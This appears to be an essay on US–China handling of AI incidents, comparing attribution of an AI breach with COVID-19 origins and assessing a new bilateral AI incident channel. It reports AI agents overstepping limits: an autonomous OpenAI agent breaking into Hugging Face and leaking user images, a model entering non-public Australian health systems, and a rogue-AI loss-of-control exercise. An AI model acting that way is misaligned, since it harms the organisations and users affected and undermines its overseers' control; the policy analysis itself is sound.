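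All four groups wanted a back channel to China to be in place before the crisis. They reached this view in the second half, once they knew they were facing a rogue AI. In a real crisis, a week of threats might have made the channel useless by then. One group added that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the US government would need a separate system it could trust.

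The players also wanted to be able to trace an AI agent to its owner quickly and tell an accident from an attack. Many pointed out that the people who could do this mostly work for AI companies, so the government might have to rely on them. A year later, it was an AI company that identified the agents.

The exercise has serious limits as evidence. Everyone played an American, and there was no Chinese team to refuse requests, offer help or make threats. Players could easily favour cooperation when China never refused it. After a week, RAND also told the players for certain who was responsible, whereas American intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 after more than six years. If the players had been evenly split between believing in the rogue AI and suspecting a Chinese deception, the second half of the exercise might have gone much worse.

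RAND designed the scenario around a loss of control and recruited some players who were already interested in AI, so the players may have accepted the idea of a rogue AI more readily than a real cabinet would. Smith and colleagues provide good evidence of what American officials would want to know, but much weaker evidence of what those officials would do, since the exercise was only two hours of role play.

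### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models and data for anyone to download. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it could not say whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted that the agent was its own. Later findings showed that the activity went back to May.

For five days, therefore, the public knew about an AI attack with no known owner. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have blamed the other in that time. This is encouraging, but five days is a very short time. Five days after the WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, no government had accused another of causing it either. The first official accusations came weeks later, when people were dying outside China.

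The dates also show how long an AI system can go wrong before outsiders hear about it. If the activity began in May, at least six weeks passed before Hugging Face disclosed it. The virus probably spread in Wuhan for a similar time before the world noticed. Software may leave better traces than a virus, but they are useful only if someone examines them.

Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model in its investigation. A company can download such a model and run it on its own computers, so it does not have to send the details of a break-in to anyone else. But an outsider who found the model on Hugging Face's machines in mid-July might easily have mistaken it for part of the attack.

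After OpenAI confessed, Chinese social media users enjoyed the company's embarrassment, according to ChinaTalk, but a state-directed outlet reported the breach soberly. State media later had another chance to use the breach when they explained why Washington wanted to talk to Beijing about AI. According to Asia Times (2026), they and other Chinese commentators said that the Trump administration feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. This explanation still portrayed the United States as weak, but it didn't require an invented story about who had attacked whom.

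### Why it did not become another Wuhan

The most important difference from COVID-19 was that OpenAI could recognise its own system, and its admission settled where the incident came from. A developer has records of what its agents did and can compare them with what the victim saw. No laboratory or farm is known to have had SARS-CoV-2 before the outbreak, so there may have been nobody who could make a similar admission, and nobody has made one.

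OpenAI also came forward, though it may have had little choice, since Hugging Face had its own evidence and other investigators might eventually have traced the agents. The Chinese government, by contrast, controlled the patients' files, market samples and laboratories in Wuhan, and could expect the information to stay secret if it said nothing.

Admitting the breach was also fairly easy, because it did little harm. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. If the agents had shut down hospitals, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to say nothing, and politicians would have looked for someone to punish. Fear of blame was the best explanation for China's secrecy over SARS and COVID-19, and the breach hardly tested whether the same fear would lead to secrecy about an AI incident.

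Finally, the attacker and the victim were both American, so they answered to the same courts, and the US government did not have to decide whether a foreign power was attacking it.

In a smaller incident that did cross a border, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

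Australia is a close American ally and could believe that without much risk. If the same model had entered a server at China's National Health Commission, and the intrusion had looked the same, an innocent explanation from an American company would have sounded like a cover story, because Chinese officials know that American agencies spy on them.

### If the source had been Chinese

A Chinese company might have been slower to admit responsibility, because it would have had to consider its own government first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used all over the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it, as security researchers normally do. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry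 about the flaw. Any Chinese company that discovered its own agent inside an American network would remember this, much as Chinese virologists presumably remember what happened to Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory after his team published the genome.

The Chinese government might have allowed a prompt admission. It could have blamed the company, as it blamed officials over SARS, and presented itself as acting responsibly. But it would first have had to establish what had happened, decide that the matter was not a state secret and choose someone to announce it. That could easily have taken longer than five days.

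Americans would also have been less willing to believe such an admission from a Chinese company. OpenAI's admission was credible because it hurt OpenAI, which until then had not been publicly identified as the source. A Chinese company already suspected of working for the state would gain by calling a break-in an accident, which is much less serious than an attack, so its statement would be weaker evidence. To be believed, the company would have to provide its logs, and it would have good commercial reasons to refuse.

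American officials already talk about Chinese AI as a source of attacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in November and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. This may well be true, but in the first days after a breach, people could quickly go from saying that a Chinese model was involved to blaming China for the attack.

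Hugging Face's experience is therefore good evidence that investigators can sometimes settle the origin of an AI incident within days. It offers little reassurance about an incident in which people have died and the suspect is a company from a rival country.

### What the two governments agreed in September

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and China announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

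The timing suggests that the breach didn't prompt this. According to Asia Times, Reuters first reported on 21 July, the day OpenAI made its admission, that a dialogue was planned, so the governments must already have been discussing one. The breach may have given them a reason to add an incident channel or to finish the work sooner.

The American and Chinese texts are short and nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council promised the same channel for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next round of the dialogue would take place "by November" according to the American text and "in November" according to the Chinese one.

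The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The term did not appear in the Chinese text or in the state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In 2020 the G7 foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement because of an argument over what to call the virus. This time each government used its own term, apparently without objection, which suggests that both wanted the agreement.

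If American officials take "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, they might not report an incident involving an ordinary one, while Chinese officials might expect them to.

The dialogue began as part of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry said the first round took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side on the incident channel. The trade link is useful because the trade negotiators meet often and know each other. But a tariff dispute could disrupt the AI talks too, just as trade tensions seem to have led Chinese health officials to pull out of the American embassy's event in 2019.

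### What the channel leaves open

Berkowitz noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes found that neither government had published who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The two governments may have settled some of this in private.

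A threshold is hard to write because experts have not agreed on one, even within a single country. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments, developers and others first agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting an incident. If the threshold is too low, governments will receive so many alerts about minor faults that they stop reading them, but if it is too high, the first alert may come after the damage is done.

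Bessent gave more detail on 10 November at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gala in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before their release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not list those subjects.

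If the final rules follow Bessent's description, they would not cover the incidents that most need a channel. A government can report that its own model has escaped only if it knows the model is its own. On 16 July nobody had publicly identified the agents inside Hugging Face, so under a rule like this the US government would have had nothing to report until OpenAI came forward. If the agents had been attacking Chinese and American companies at the same time, each government might have waited for the other to call.

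The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this mistake in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either could ask the other for information.

| | Health regulations in 2020 | US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | US–China channel, as described so far |
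|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | An outbreak that may be an international emergency | A possible nuclear detonation, even if unexplained | A serious incident involving the government's own models |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | Immediately | "Swiftly", with no number of hours published |
| Evidence to send | Case numbers, laboratory results and, if possible, the source | None specified | None published |
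| Right to ask questions | The WHO must ask, and the state must reply within 24 hours | Either side may ask | None published |
| Inspections | Only by consent | None | None published |

Christopher LaRoche also drew on Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow when he wrote about the channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for an alert or common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

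COVID-19 suggests that a good reporting rule would not be enough. China had a duty to report and to keep sending details, yet it released the genome only after Zhang had published it, and it never handed over the first patients' full records. Direct contact was not enough either. The heads of the two countries' disease-control agencies spoke by telephone on 4 January 2020, but Beijing's account of the call doesn't mention a genome.

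The AI channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and the Pentagon said that China declined the call. Beijing has often suspended military contacts when it is angry, which is when American officials think they are most useful. If it treats the AI channel the same way, the channel will work only for small incidents.

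A US–China channel could still help. Even without evidence, a quick message saying "this is not ours, and it is attacking us too" might stop an American president from retaliating in the first few hours. In January 2020 delay did harm, but nobody was deciding whether to launch a counterattack. An AI crisis might require that decision on the first day, so a channel that only gave leaders more time would be more useful than it would have been in the pandemic.

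According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has said that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though mutual distrust might hinder this. Such exchanges would at least give officials practice in answering each other.

### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They were friendly, but large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

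The two governments described the results differently. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go well beyond Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account attributes this view to Xi alone and mentions neither the incident channel nor any agreement on military AI. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports a deal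 on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the phrase appears in neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's published remarks. Until the governments publish a joint text, it is safer to assume that they agreed on little beyond the principle of human control.

A rule that no AI system may launch an attack without a person's approval would help in some crises, because an unexplained attack by an AI system would be less likely to be official policy. But the rule would not help identify the attacker, and neither government could easily check that the other was following it.

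As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November round of the dialogue, and there seems to be no public account of a separate meeting after that. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met quietly. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a notice for a discussion on 23 November, still treats the dialogue and the channel as works in progress.

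Further meetings can produce only limited results. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. A bilateral channel does not require global regulation, but a binding duty to report incidents or hand over evidence might look like regulation to Trump. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

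### Accusations of copying

In September 2026, the month of the summit, US officials accused Chinese firms of copying American AI models. A company can copy a model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, without stealing the original model's files. This technique is called distillation. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025.

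This dispute about origins resembles the one over COVID-19, except that the accuser holds most of the evidence. An American company can see which accounts asked its model suspicious questions, but it may not want to publish its customers' records or reveal how it detected the copying. Outsiders can test the Chinese model for similarities to the American one, but these prove little on their own, because the internet is full of text written by American models and a developer could train on it by accident.

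The governments agreed on the incident channel despite the accusations. China likewise agreed to the WHO's joint study soon after American leaders blamed a laboratory in Wuhan. Both cases suggest that governments can reach agreements even while accusing each other. The study in Wuhan ran into trouble later, when the investigators asked for evidence.

Copying could also cause trouble at that stage. After an AI incident, Chinese investigators would want to read what the agent had written as it worked, including its reasoning. That record would also be excellent training material for a competitor, so an American company that believes Chinese firms are copying its models would have a strong reason to refuse, even if it had nothing to hide. Chinese companies would probably be just as protective of their own models' records.

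Copying also makes it harder to tell whose agent attacked. A model trained on an American model's outputs may write and solve problems like the American model, and may even give that model's name when asked what it is. Investigators who had the agent's messages but not the model's files could therefore blame the wrong country.
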